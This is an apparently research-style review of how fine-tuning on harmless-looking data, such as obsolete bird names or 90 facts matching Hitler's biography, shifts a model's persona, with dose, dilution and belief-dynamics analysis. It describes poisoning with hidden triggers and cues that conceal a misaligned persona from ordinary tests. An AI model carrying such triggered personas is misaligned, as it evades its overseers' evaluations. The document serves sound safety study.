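# How many innocuous examples it takes for fine-tuning to shift a model's persona, and how mixing dilutes the effect

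## Persona shifts from innocuous data, and how the dose is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to teach it a skill, a tone or a format. It can also change how the model behaves on unrelated prompts, although developers expect a model fine-tuned on recipes, for example, to change only in how it writes recipes. Researchers use the word persona for a consistent pattern of behaviour and self-description that a model shows across unrelated prompts. If the fine-tuning examples jointly fit a certain kind of person or a certain period, the model can take on that persona in unrelated conversations, even when no single example is objectionable. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect in December 2025 and called it weird generalization. How worrying it is depends on the dose, which can mean at least four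 different things.

### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of prompts and responses. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, write such a dataset as D = {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ is the response the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that each response becomes more probable after its prompt. At each step, the training program averages the corrections computed from a small group of examples, called a batch, and updates the weights once. The learning rate scales the size of each update. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, and models are often trained on small datasets for several epochs.

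Many experimenters fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and a lower rank means fewer numbers to train. The experiments in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) vary dataset size, epochs, batch size, learning rate, LoRA rank and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero), any of which might change how far a persona spreads.

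### Two standard datasets

Most later work reuses two datasets, and the simpler one is a list of birds. Each prompt asks for the name of a bird species, and each response is one of 208 now-obsolete American names, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that Betley's group trained GPT-4.1 on these names and got a broad 19th-century persona. The same group found a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

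The other dataset has 90 biographical questions, with answers that match Adolf Hitler's life without naming him. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a favourite composer, Wagner. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quote an answer about being born in Austria near the German border. Although a great many people could truthfully give any one of these answers, hardly anyone but Hitler could give all 90.

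In the published version, the 90 answers come with 3,000 ordinary examples. The prompts for these examples come from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote the responses itself, so training on them changes it very little. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction, and the persona appears only when a prompt contains that instruction.

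Both datasets are innocuous in the sense that matters for dose, because each example is harmless by itself, whatever the outcome of training. The papers often classify data by outcome instead. Dubiński and colleagues call data misaligned if a model fine-tuned on it alone becomes broadly misaligned, so they group the Hitler answers with insecure code. Clarke and colleagues call the old bird names "poison". But a programming answer with a hidden security hole is harmful by itself, and each further example repeats the fault, whereas a taste for Wagner suggests nothing without the other answers. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on openly harmful data, is therefore only a proxy for the innocuous case. So are poisoning experiments, in which someone plants examples to install a chosen behaviour.

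Innocuous data can still be easy to spot. Ye and colleagues point out that an auditor would immediately flag a dataset of only bird names, because real post-training data does not look like that.

### Count, share, exposures and steps

The count is the number of distinct examples in the dataset that carry the pattern, such as the old bird names or the biographical answers. The share is that count divided by the total number of examples, including filler. Exposures are the number of times the model trains on a pattern-carrying example, which is the count multiplied by the number of epochs. Training steps are the number of weight updates, which is the total number of examples multiplied by the number of epochs and divided by the batch size.

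Betley's group trained on the biographical mixture for 7 epochs with a batch size of 14, and Dubiński and colleagues kept those settings. The dose comes to:

- share: 90 / 3,090 = 2.9%
- exposures: 90 × 7 = 630
- steps: 3,090 × 7 / 14 = 1,545 (a few more or fewer, depending on how the software treats an incomplete last batch)
- pattern-bearing examples per batch: 14 × 2.9% ≈ 0.4

The last figure is an average. If the order is random, about two batches in three contain no biographical answers, and most of the others contain just one, alongside thirteen ordinary examples. Training on the 90 answers without filler, at the same settings, would take 45 steps with fourteen biographical answers in each. The number of biographical answers and the number of exposures would be the same as in the mixture, but the number of steps and the makeup of the batches would be very different.

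The number of exposures equals steps × batch size × share, so changing one of these quantities means changing at least one other. For example, if the share is halved while exposures and batch size stay fixed, the number of steps must double.

One set of experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggests which quantities matter, though it used a poisoning task some distance from personas. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on number lists that a copy of the model wrote while instructed to answer in German. The lists contain no German, and every prompt for them mentions a user called Michael. Once the training data also included ordinary number lists, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German. With 5,000 Michael lists and 100,000 ordinary ones, each seen ten times, the German rate averaged 72.0% in one set of runs and 76.7% in another. With ten times as many lists of both kinds, each seen once, it averaged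 84.0%. Both setups had 50,000 exposures to Michael lists and about 8,200 training steps, so a repeated example had nearly as much effect as a new one.

Batch size made a larger difference. With 500 marked lists among 100,000 ordinary ones, the rate of German output was 0% in every run at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. One of three runs produced German at 128, and all three did at 256, at rates between 2% and 24%. The count, share and exposures of marked lists were the same in all these runs, and the runs with smaller batches took more steps. But the average number of marked lists per batch rose from 0.08 at the smallest size to 1.27 at the largest.

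These exposure counts leave out the learning rate. The same 630 exposures at twice the learning rate are a different dose, and published rates are not always on the same scale. Clarke and colleagues train Qwen3-8B on bird names at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tune GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's interface and report a learning-rate multiplier of 2, which can't be compared directly with Clarke's rate.

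### Two ways to dilute

An experimenter can lower the share of pattern-bearing examples by adding filler, which leaves their count and exposures unchanged but makes training longer. Replacing some of them with filler instead keeps the dataset size and training length constant, but lowers their count and exposures along with the share. The table shows these quantities for the biographical answers. Its second row is the published mixture, and the other rows are illustrations with the same 7 epochs and batch size of 14.

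| Dataset | Count | Share | Exposures | Steps | Per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 answers, no filler | 90 | 100% | 630 | 45 | 14 |
| 90 answers + 3,000 filler | 90 | 2.9% | 630 | 1,545 | 0.41 |
| Filler added: 90 + 8,910 | 90 | 1.0% | 630 | 4,500 | 0.14 |
| Answers replaced: 31 + 3,059 | 31 | 1.0% | 217 | 1,545 | 0.14 |

A graph with share on its horizontal axis would put the last two datasets at the same point, even though one has almost three times as many exposures as the other, spread over almost three times as many steps.

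Clarke and colleagues ran both designs on the bird names, and the results differed. Requests for the old names began with "Michael:". The filler was the same requests from James or Alice, answered with names from Audubon's book that are still in use, so it resembled the old-name data far more closely than ordinary chat would. They then measured how often the model answered Michael's general questions in a 19th-century manner. When they kept 600 old-name examples and added 20,000 filler examples, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, did so in 77.3% of answers. When they fixed the dataset at 5,000 examples, of which 200 carried old names, the rate was 32.0%. The first rate was higher even though old names made up a smaller share of the data (2.9%, compared with 4.0%), so share alone does not predict the rate.

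The rate also followed a different curve depending on whether the number of old-name examples or the total number of examples was fixed. With 600 old-name examples, the rate stayed low up to 1,000 filler examples, began to climb at 3,000 and was highest at 20,000, the largest amount tested. With a total of 5,000 examples, it peaked for Gemma when old names made up 8% and 15% of the data, and was at most 4.9% when they made up 60% or more. Whether filler can strengthen a persona seems to depend on how similar it is to the data that carries the pattern, since the persona hardly ever appeared when the filler was general instructions.

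Adding filler also lengthens training, which might by itself account for the rise. Clarke and colleagues tested this by training Gemma on 100 old-name examples and 20,500 filler examples for the same 3,864 steps. The rate was 7.7%, so extra steps alone do not produce the persona. The test is weaker evidence about what does, because it cut the number of old-name examples, their exposures and their share of the data by the same factor of six. The 77.3% rate came from batches of 16 that held about 0.47 old-name examples each. The number lists also showed an effect with few marked examples per batch. With 1,500 marked lists and 400,000 ordinary ones, a batch held 0.48 marked lists on average, and the German rate still peaked at 42% or more in every run. With 500 marked lists, two of the three runs at 0.64 per batch produced no German, so the number per batch does not determine the outcome by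 itself.

### What counts as a shift

The most direct measure is the self-identification rate, the fraction of answers in which the model claims the suggested identity. Dubiński and colleagues ask "What is your name?" 1,000 times and count the responses that contain "Hitler". Berczi and colleagues ask five biographical questions, including the mother's name and the year of birth, and have a judge model decide whether each answer matches the suggested identity.

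A 19th-century persona has no name for the model to claim, so experimenters using the bird data count answers typical of the era. Clarke and colleagues asked the model ten general questions on topics such as energy, immigration and the number of US states, and a judge model labelled each answer as ordinary or 19th-century. The judge model applies the 19th-century label too readily. In a blind check of 220 answers given that label, a human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5%, and much of the rest had archaic fragments without a consistent character. On a subsample of 40, the same rater accepted 47.5% and a stricter rater accepted 27.5%. Ye and colleagues allow for partial cases by scoring each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

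The misalignment rate is the fraction of answers to unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, that a judge model scores as harmful or hostile to human interests. Papers calculate it differently. Dubiński and colleagues exclude incoherent answers, at least in their insecure-code experiments, while Clarke and colleagues keep them in the denominator. Berczi and colleagues instead report an average alignment score from 0 to 100, so a score of 80 does not mean that 20% of answers were misaligned.

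These measures can disagree badly. When Berczi and colleagues put the biographical facts in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave Hitler's particulars in about 90% of answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. In the fine-tuned mixture, Dubiński and colleagues found 31% self-identification but only 11% misaligned answers. Part of the reason is probably that a question about the model's name is closer to the biographical examples than a question about philosophy is. The choice of questions also matters. For Llama 3.3 70B, Berczi and colleagues measured a fall in alignment from about 92 to 53 on five questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38, many of which gave the persona little opportunity to show. The measures can also disagree on the bird data, for a different reason. A model that says there are 26 US states, which was correct in 1838, is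 giving a clearly era-typical answer that no alignment judge should penalize.

These rates are hard to interpret without the same measurement on the untuned model. Untuned Qwen3-8B already gives misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under one of the system prompts that Clarke and colleagues use, so the 6.7% they found after one kind of training shows almost no effect. Ye and colleagues count an effect only if it exceeds the upper end of the untuned model's 95% confidence interval. That rule would exclude most of the personality shifts that *Objective Matters* (2026) found after fine-tuning on mathematics problems at small and medium training budgets, because they stayed within the confidence intervals.

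A control dataset, similar in form but without the pattern, is needed to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of fine-tuning itself. An untuned baseline can't separate the two. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a robustness score based on a questionnaire that models answer under assigned personas. The score fell by 38% to 47% after training on harmful data, but it also fell by 26% after training on good medical advice. For the old bird names, the natural control is the list of Audubon's names still in use. Models trained only on that list showed the 19th-century persona in at most 4.9% of answers. For the biography, the equivalent control would be ninety answers that don't fit any particular person.

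The same data and settings can produce different models because of chance factors such as the order of the examples, so experimenters repeat the training with several random seeds. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on a variant of the biographical mixture with a fixed system prompt attached. Under one of their test prompts, some of these models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. Averages over three runs can also vary widely. When Clarke and colleagues repeated their number-list experiment with freshly generated data and a slightly different LoRA setting, the mean German rate at a share of 30% fell from 58.7% to 36.7%. In the bird experiment at constant dataset size, they also left out four Qwen3-8B runs in which the persona had appeared in at least 10% of answers to prompts with no name. Their averages there therefore describe only personas that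 appear mainly when the cue is present.

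## The theory that evidence adds up, and its test in prompts

Predicting how a persona rate changes with the dose requires a theory of what each example contributes. The most explicit theory comes from work on in-context learning, where the examples appear in the prompt before the question and the model's weights don't change. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats every example as evidence about which persona the answers should follow, and derives an S-shaped curve from that idea. Berczi and colleagues then applied the theory to the biographical facts about Hitler, mostly in prompts and more loosely in fine-tuning.

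### The belief-dynamics model

Suppose that a model's answers can follow either a target persona, c, or anything else, c′. A set of examples, x, changes the odds between them by Bayes' rule:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The prior odds, p(c)/p(c′), reflect how readily the model adopts the persona without any examples. The likelihood ratio, p(x|c)/p(x|c′), compares how probable the examples are under the two possibilities. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each independent example adds its own amount to the log-odds. The S shape comes from converting the log-odds, z, back to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises slowly near 0, steeply around one half and slowly again near 1. In this literature, "belief" means the resulting probability, and the mathematics doesn't require the model to hold opinions.

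Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer that contradicts it. All the examples in their prompts fit the persona, so the evidence for it should grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier measurements had shown that further examples count for less as a prompt gets longer, and they allow for this with an exponent. Their final formula is:

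log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the effect of additional examples diminishes. The term a·m represents activation steering, which adds a vector of strength m to the model's activations. Without steering, this term is zero, and the persona becomes more likely than not once N exceeds (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The main test asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether it would make a given statement. The example answers in the prompt fitted one of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Half the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so a general tendency to agree would not be mistaken for adopting the persona. As the number of examples increased, up to 128, the probability of an in-character answer followed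 the predicted S-shaped curve. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

Those correlations are less decisive than they look. The held-out data came from steering strengths not used in the fit, so the test mostly shows that the formula interpolates well between strengths. It is weaker evidence that the formula can predict the effect of a large dose from that of a small one. The formula also has four adjustable parameters, fits averages better than raw answers, and allows for only two possibilities at a time. The examples also display the trait directly. For instance, agreeing that one would do whatever it takes to get what one wants is already a Machiavellian answer. Applying the theory to innocuous examples requires the further assumption that weak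 clues add up in the same way as open statements.

### A worked example

In the simplest case, there is no steering and later facts count as much as earlier ones (α = 0). As an illustration, suppose each fact adds one unit of log-odds and the prior is −6, so that the midpoint falls at 6 facts. Before any facts, the odds of the persona are e⁻⁶, or about 1 to 400. Each fact multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, because its answer is that many times as probable from the persona as from the ordinary assistant. The last column of the table shows a version with diminishing evidence (α = 0.5), adjusted to keep the same prior and midpoint.

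| Facts | Log-odds (α = 0) | Persona rate (α = 0) | Persona rate (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | −3 | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | +4 | 98% | 85% |
| 15 | +9 | over 99.9% | 97% |

In the α = 0 column, every fact raises the log-odds by the same amount, but the change in the persona rate depends on the rate before the fact is added. The first fact raises the rate from 0.2% to 0.7%, and the sixth raises it from 27% to 50%. A developer who tested only the first three facts would see a rate of at most 5% and might conclude that the data are nearly harmless, even though those three facts cover half the distance in log-odds to a 50% rate.

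Real facts don't all provide the same amount of evidence. Many people like Wagner, but far fewer were born in an Austrian town near the German border, so the birthplace narrows down the persona more. Simple addition also requires the facts to be independent once the persona is known, and some facts overlap. For example, a childhood in Austria adds little evidence after a birthplace in Austria.

### What adding evidence implies for dilution

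An example that the persona and the assistant would answer in exactly the same way has a likelihood ratio of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the example adds no evidence for either. Under this simple version of the theory, the persona rate depends on the number of facts, not their share of the examples, so ten facts give a 98% rate whether they stand alone or among a thousand neutral examples.

Two details could undermine that result. One is the discount for longer prompts. Bigelow and colleagues apply it to the number of examples, but all the examples in their experiments support the persona, so we can't tell from their data whether neutral examples would count toward the discount too. If they do, they would weaken the persona even though they contain no evidence against it. With α = 0.5, as in the table, six facts mixed with 18 neutral examples would give a persona rate of 5%, compared with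 50% for the six facts alone.

Ordinary filler is probably slight evidence against the persona. A competent modern solution to a school mathematics problem, for example, is a little more likely from an AI assistant than from a politician born in 1889. In the published mixture of 90 biographical answers and 3,000 ordinary examples, the biographical answers would supply 90 units of evidence at the illustrative rate, or 84 after subtracting the prior. The ordinary examples would cancel this if each subtracted 0.028 units, which corresponds to a response only about 3% more probable from the assistant than from the politician.

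Examples that openly contradict the persona should lower the persona rate faster. If an answer such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace" subtracts half a unit of log-odds, a prompt with ten facts and ten such answers has log-odds of −1 and a persona rate of 27%. With twenty of each, the rate is 98%. Facts make up 50% of the examples in both prompts, so their share again does not determine the persona rate.

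Measuring the strength of counter-evidence is harder than this arithmetic suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning experiments with openly harmful data, a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. Differences in response length explained most of this effect. When the researchers equalized the lengths while keeping the content, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

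A reliable cue changes the calculation more than either kind of added data. If all the facts carry a tag and all the assistant answers lack it, the model can keep two separate sums:

- log-odds on tagged prompts = prior + evidence from the tagged examples
- log-odds on untagged prompts = prior + evidence from the untagged examples

With ten tagged facts and ten untagged assistant answers, the persona rate should be 98% on tagged prompts and practically zero elsewhere. Without tags, the same twenty examples gave 27% everywhere. The cue therefore strengthens the persona on tagged prompts and hides it from tests that use ordinary prompts. The formatting instruction in the published biographical mixture is such a cue. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes similar evidence from openly harmful data, where dilution hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the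 training context.

### The optimisation account

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce the training loss, a measure of how improbable the training responses are under the model. It does not apply Bayes' rule to a list of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects. On the inference account, the data are evidence about what kind of author wrote them. On the accumulation account, the broad change is a by-product, because some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

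The second explanation gives filler a more active role. If a share s of each batch carries the pattern, the average correction is:

s × (correction from pattern-bearing examples) + (1 − s) × (correction from filler)

When the model wrote the filler responses itself, training on them changes the weights little at first. But if the persona begins to spread to ordinary prompts, the filler responses become less probable, and training on them then pushes the weights back. Filler that is neutral as evidence can therefore still counteract the persona, but only while the persona interferes with ordinary answers. It would not counteract a change that affects only prompts with the cue. Under both accounts, then, a mixture with a clear cue should produce a conditional persona, so finding one does not show which account is right.

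Without filler, nothing in the data penalizes a broad change. A broad change may also be easier to learn, as Anna Soligo and colleagues argued for harmful data in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that the general solution did better than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. A plausible reason is that the general solution is one change applied everywhere, while the narrow solution needs the same change plus a rule for when to apply it.

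Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and was meaningfully better aligned on other questions. In most of their comparisons across models and datasets, broad misalignment also grew as the training loss fell. This suggests that training does not easily reach a narrow solution, although the schedules may all have led to the same solution.

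The two accounts differ most clearly on repetition. Under the inference account, taken literally, seeing the same example again adds no evidence, so the effect depends on the number of distinct examples. Under the optimisation account, each repeat updates the model again, so the number of exposures and the learning rate matter. In number-list experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a repeated list had nearly the same effect as a new one. This fits the optimisation account better, but it is only indirect evidence about personas.

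The effect of variety, however, supports the theory that evidence adds up. If bad advice is evidence about its author, carelessness in four fields should be stronger evidence than the same amount of carelessness in one. If the fields instead compete for the same weight updates, spreading a fixed amount of bad advice across them should weaken the broad effect. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of harmful data caused more broad misalignment when spread over four domains. The increase was larger than merging separately trained models or matching the variety of the data could explain. The result comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model. An innocuous version of the test would compare ninety facts from one part of a person's life with ninety from all parts of it.

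Nadaf also found signs that the relevant persona exists before fine-tuning, as the idea of prior odds requires. He identified a small set of activation directions in the original model that separated a reckless speaker from a cautious one when both produced identical text. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful data cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, but it also removed the narrow behaviour the data were meant to teach. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

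The first training step gave a weaker signal. A step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code framed as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two shared. A first step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than one on insecure code did. Much of the early movement evidently has little to do with what the data imply about their author.

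### Dose curves in prompts

Berczi and colleagues put prompts and fine-tuning on one scale:

log-odds of a persona = prior + fine-tuning term + in-context term

They argue that a model can adopt a broad persona because it explains many answers at once. "The speaker is Hitler" accounts for all 90 biographical answers, whereas narrow exceptions need a separate assumption for each answer. Bayesian reasoning favours the single explanation even if it starts out much less probable.

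Their main experiment set the fine-tuning term to zero. They placed k biographical question-answer pairs in the prompt, then asked five identity questions and five alignment questions, each 20 times in separate conversations. This gave 100 answers on each measure for every value of k. Llama 3.3 70B claimed Hitler's identity in half of its answers at about 6 facts and in nearly all by 15.

A rate near 50% from 100 answers has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In the worked example, one fact near the midpoint moves the rate by about 25 points, so an error of that size would shift the estimated midpoint by less than half a fact. The true uncertainty is larger because twenty answers to the same question are not independent. Both persona-rate columns in the worked example agree with the two reported landmarks, so the landmarks alone aren't enough to determine how quickly the effect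 of each additional fact shrinks.

The size of the fall in Llama's alignment score is less certain than the rise in identity. The post's summary says the score fell from about 92 to 53, but its detailed results put the score at only 20 to 30 with 32 facts. The 53 may come from a prompt with fewer facts, but the post does not say so. Either way, the fall is large for a prompt that contains only biographical trivia.

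Qwen3-Next 80B, from Alibaba, needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most resistant. GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90% identification, although under the belief-dynamics formula enough evidence should bring the rate arbitrarily close to 100%. Such a ceiling could arise if one of the questions often triggers an ordinary assistant answer regardless of the number of facts.

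GPT-4.1 is not resistant to every persona. Berczi and colleagues also used examples based on the Terminator films, in which the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With a 1984 prefix, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after a single example, and the rate levelled off at 70% to 79%. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples. In the 1995 version, the rate stayed between 2% and 8% for both models. Facts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt produced president-related answers 40% to 60% of the time at 32 examples. A single prior for each model cannot explain this pattern, so the prior, the strength of the evidence or both must also depend on the persona.

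The most extensive follow-up shows how unusual the Hitler curve is. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin and Marie Curie and five of them general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. They asked five identity questions five times each. The average identification rate was:

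| Facts in the prompt | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average identification rate | 0.3% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 37% | 47% | 50% |

Six facts brought this average to 10%, compared with about 50% for Hitler on the same model. Individual personas may still emerge abruptly, because averaging several steep curves with different midpoints produces a shallow one. Famous figures reached 80% to 100%, while obscure ones stayed at 0%, so "about six facts" describes only one very famous person in one model. A persona that stays at 0% up to 32 facts might have a low prior or weak evidence per fact, and these can't be told apart until the curve starts to rise.

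Prompts also conveyed a persona's identity more fully than its outlook. A judge model scored how fully answers to open-ended questions expressed that outlook. With 32 facts, the average was only 30 out of 100, compared with 59 for a system prompt that named and described the persona. Part of that gap arose because some personas never appeared with the facts, but even the system prompt, which produced the right identity every time, left much of the outlook unexpressed.

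### Mixtures and failures in prompts

Berczi and colleagues tested the idea of two separate beliefs with equal numbers of biographical facts and assistant answers, such as one saying that an AI has no birthplace. They put each fact between an opening and a closing tag and left the assistant answers untagged. Llama's identification rate approached 100% on tagged questions but stayed closer to the ordinary assistant's on untagged ones. When they tagged the assistant answers instead, the persona appeared on untagged questions, so the effect depended on the tags and not only on the content of the facts.

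Two fully separate sums would imply a stronger result than "closer to the ordinary assistant", so some evidence seems to carry over between cases with and without the cue. Belief also shifted faster with tagged examples than with untagged ones, whichever kind of answer carried the tags. The simple formula doesn't explain this asymmetry, but the tags may make examples easier to match to a tagged question.

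The mixture has limited relevance to dilution. Half the examples carried the pattern, compared with 2.9% in the published fine-tuning dataset, and the rest were explicit counter-evidence. Berczi and colleagues report that such counter-evidence slows the transition to the persona, as the theory predicts. Their post describes no prompt that mixes a few facts with many ordinary requests, which would test whether neutral filler really has no effect on the transition.

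The nearest check comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who replaced the biographical facts with neutral encyclopaedia facts or with facts drawn at random from other personas. They used a probe rather than measuring identification. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They compared its results for false claims that the persona's contemporaries would have believed and false claims on similar topics that they would have rejected. In Llama, the probe favoured the period's own errors by 0.88 on its scale with the matching facts, 0.67 with facts from other personas, and 0.33 to 0.36 with neutral facts. In Qwen3-8B, only the matching facts had a positive effect. Much of Llama's shift therefore came from having any facts in the prompt, especially biographical ones. Filler that is neutral about a particular identity may still move a model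 towards an era or a style.

The theory also has to explain why three datasets that Betley's group had used for fine-tuning produced essentially no persona shift in prompts, even with 90 examples. These datasets covered old bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the lists do not point to a coherent character that is well represented in the model's original training data, and a list of old bird names does suggest a period and a reference book more than a person.

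That can't be the whole explanation for the birds, because fine-tuning on them gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona. The prompts may have contained too few names. The full dataset has 208, and if each name added only 0.03 units in the worked example, 90 names would give a persona rate of 4% and 208 would give 56%. Another possibility is that the names overlap so much as evidence that the ninetieth adds almost nothing, since "someone is reading from an old bird book" explains them all. In that case, a longer prompt would not help. Testing bird prompts with more than 90 names would help distinguish these explanations.

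### From prompts to fine-tuning

A prompt experiment can show that a model already links a set of harmless facts to a persona, and it lets researchers compare facts, personas and cues without training a model. It cannot show how many examples fine-tuning needs. The model can use all the facts in a prompt together when it answers, but a training batch contains only a few of them, so any connection between batches has to build up in the weights. Prompts also have no learning rate or epochs. A negative result in prompts does not rule out a persona after fine-tuning, as the bird names show.

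A model may also treat the prompt as a request to role-play. In early follow-up work, Berczi and colleagues found some answers that openly treated the persona as an imitation, in the first or third person, and others that showed no sign of this. They had not yet established whether the proportion of each differs after fine-tuning. If it does, the same identification rate could reflect two rather different changes.

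Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that prompts and harmful fine-tuning generalize differently. They measured the distance, in the model's activations, between ordinary user questions and a set of insecure-code training examples. After fine-tuning on that code, the correlation between a question's distance and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.75 across four models, so answers to more distant questions were less harmful. With eight harmful demonstrations in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the correlation was +0.43. But the demonstrations were harmful answers to general questions, and the distances were apparently still measured from the insecure code, so there was little reason to expect the same pattern. A fair test would use the same examples in the prompt and in fine-tuning.

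When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If the only thing that mattered in training were what the content implied about its author, changing the format should have had much less effect. Format can even work against content. When Berczi and colleagues gave lightly fine-tuned models a few assistant-style answers as counter-evidence, the Hitler persona at first became more common, perhaps because the question-and-answer layout resembled the training data.

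Sturgeon and colleagues give some reason to think persona fine-tuning resembles prompting more than harmful fine-tuning does. Training Llama on 300 in-character answers moved the persona's false beliefs only 0.05 of the way from false to true on the probe's scale, and the model defended them under challenge 14% of the time. After harmful fine-tuning, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. But the 300 answers portrayed the character openly, and a system prompt named the persona during the tests. Neither is true when a model has to piece together an identity from scattered harmless facts.

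The published evidence for the prompt curves is thin. Berczi and colleagues promised a full paper with code and evaluation details, but in June 2026 Sturgeon and colleagues were still citing the LessWrong post. Counter-evidence in the prompt weakened fine-tuned personas, though less after more epochs, which fits the idea that fine-tuning and prompts act on a shared scale. But the equation combining the two is less complete than the formula for prompts alone. Berczi and colleagues give no rule for how the fine-tuning term grows with example count, exposures or learning rate, and they leave fitting fine-tuning and prompts jointly to future work.

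## Fine-tuning on innocuous data alone: how few examples are enough

The prompt experiments don't show how many harmless examples it takes to instill a persona through fine-tuning. The simplest way to find out is to train on those examples alone, without filler, though this setting is artificial. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a paper on ideological shifts after fine-tuning, cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that narrow data alone is an unrealistic proxy for full training and that experimenters should mix in benign data. But if the persona is meant to appear on ordinary prompts, each example should have its largest effect without filler, so a number of examples that is too small here would probably be too small in a mixture too.

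Ninety examples are enough to make GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler in most of its answers, and about 150 can measurably change the behaviour of much smaller models. Neither experiment included smaller datasets, so the minimum could be well below both numbers.

### Ninety facts, repeated

Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 biographical answers, with no tags or filler, and tested checkpoints (saved copies of the model) over five epochs. The model gave Hitler's personal details in 71% of its answers to the identity questions after two epochs and in 99% after five. The number of examples stayed at 90, while the number of exposures rose from 180 to 450.

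If each checkpoint answered the usual five questions 20 times, the 95% intervals are roughly 61% to 79% and 95% to 99.8%, so the rise is too large to be sampling noise. But both figures apparently come from one training run, and another run could reach 71% earlier or later. The post doesn't give the batch size or learning rate. At the batch size of 14 that Betley's group used for the biographical mixture, two epochs would take about 13 weight updates and five epochs about 32, which is very little training for such a large change.

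The later epochs seem to have added less than the earlier ones. In log-odds, the rate was 0.9 (71%) after two epochs and 4.6 (99%) after five, so the last three added about 1.2 units each. If untuned GPT-4.1 would give Hitler's details in one answer in a thousand, it would start at −6.9, and the first two epochs would have added about 3.9 units each. Given the interval around 99%, each later epoch could have added between 0.7 and 1.8 units, but even 1.8 is less than the early epochs added, as long as the untuned model gives matching answers less than about 6% of the time. A learning rate that falls during training, as many do, would produce the same slowdown.

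The inference account and the optimisation account make similar predictions for this experiment. The rate climbed from 71% to 99% on the same 90 facts, which should not happen if a repeated fact adds no evidence. The inference account could still explain the rise if the model had not fully learned the answers after two passes, because later passes would still have been delivering the original evidence. On that view, repetition helps only until the model has learned the whole set, and the number of distinct facts limits how far the persona can shift. The optimisation account also predicts a slowdown, because the corrections shrink as the model fits the answers.

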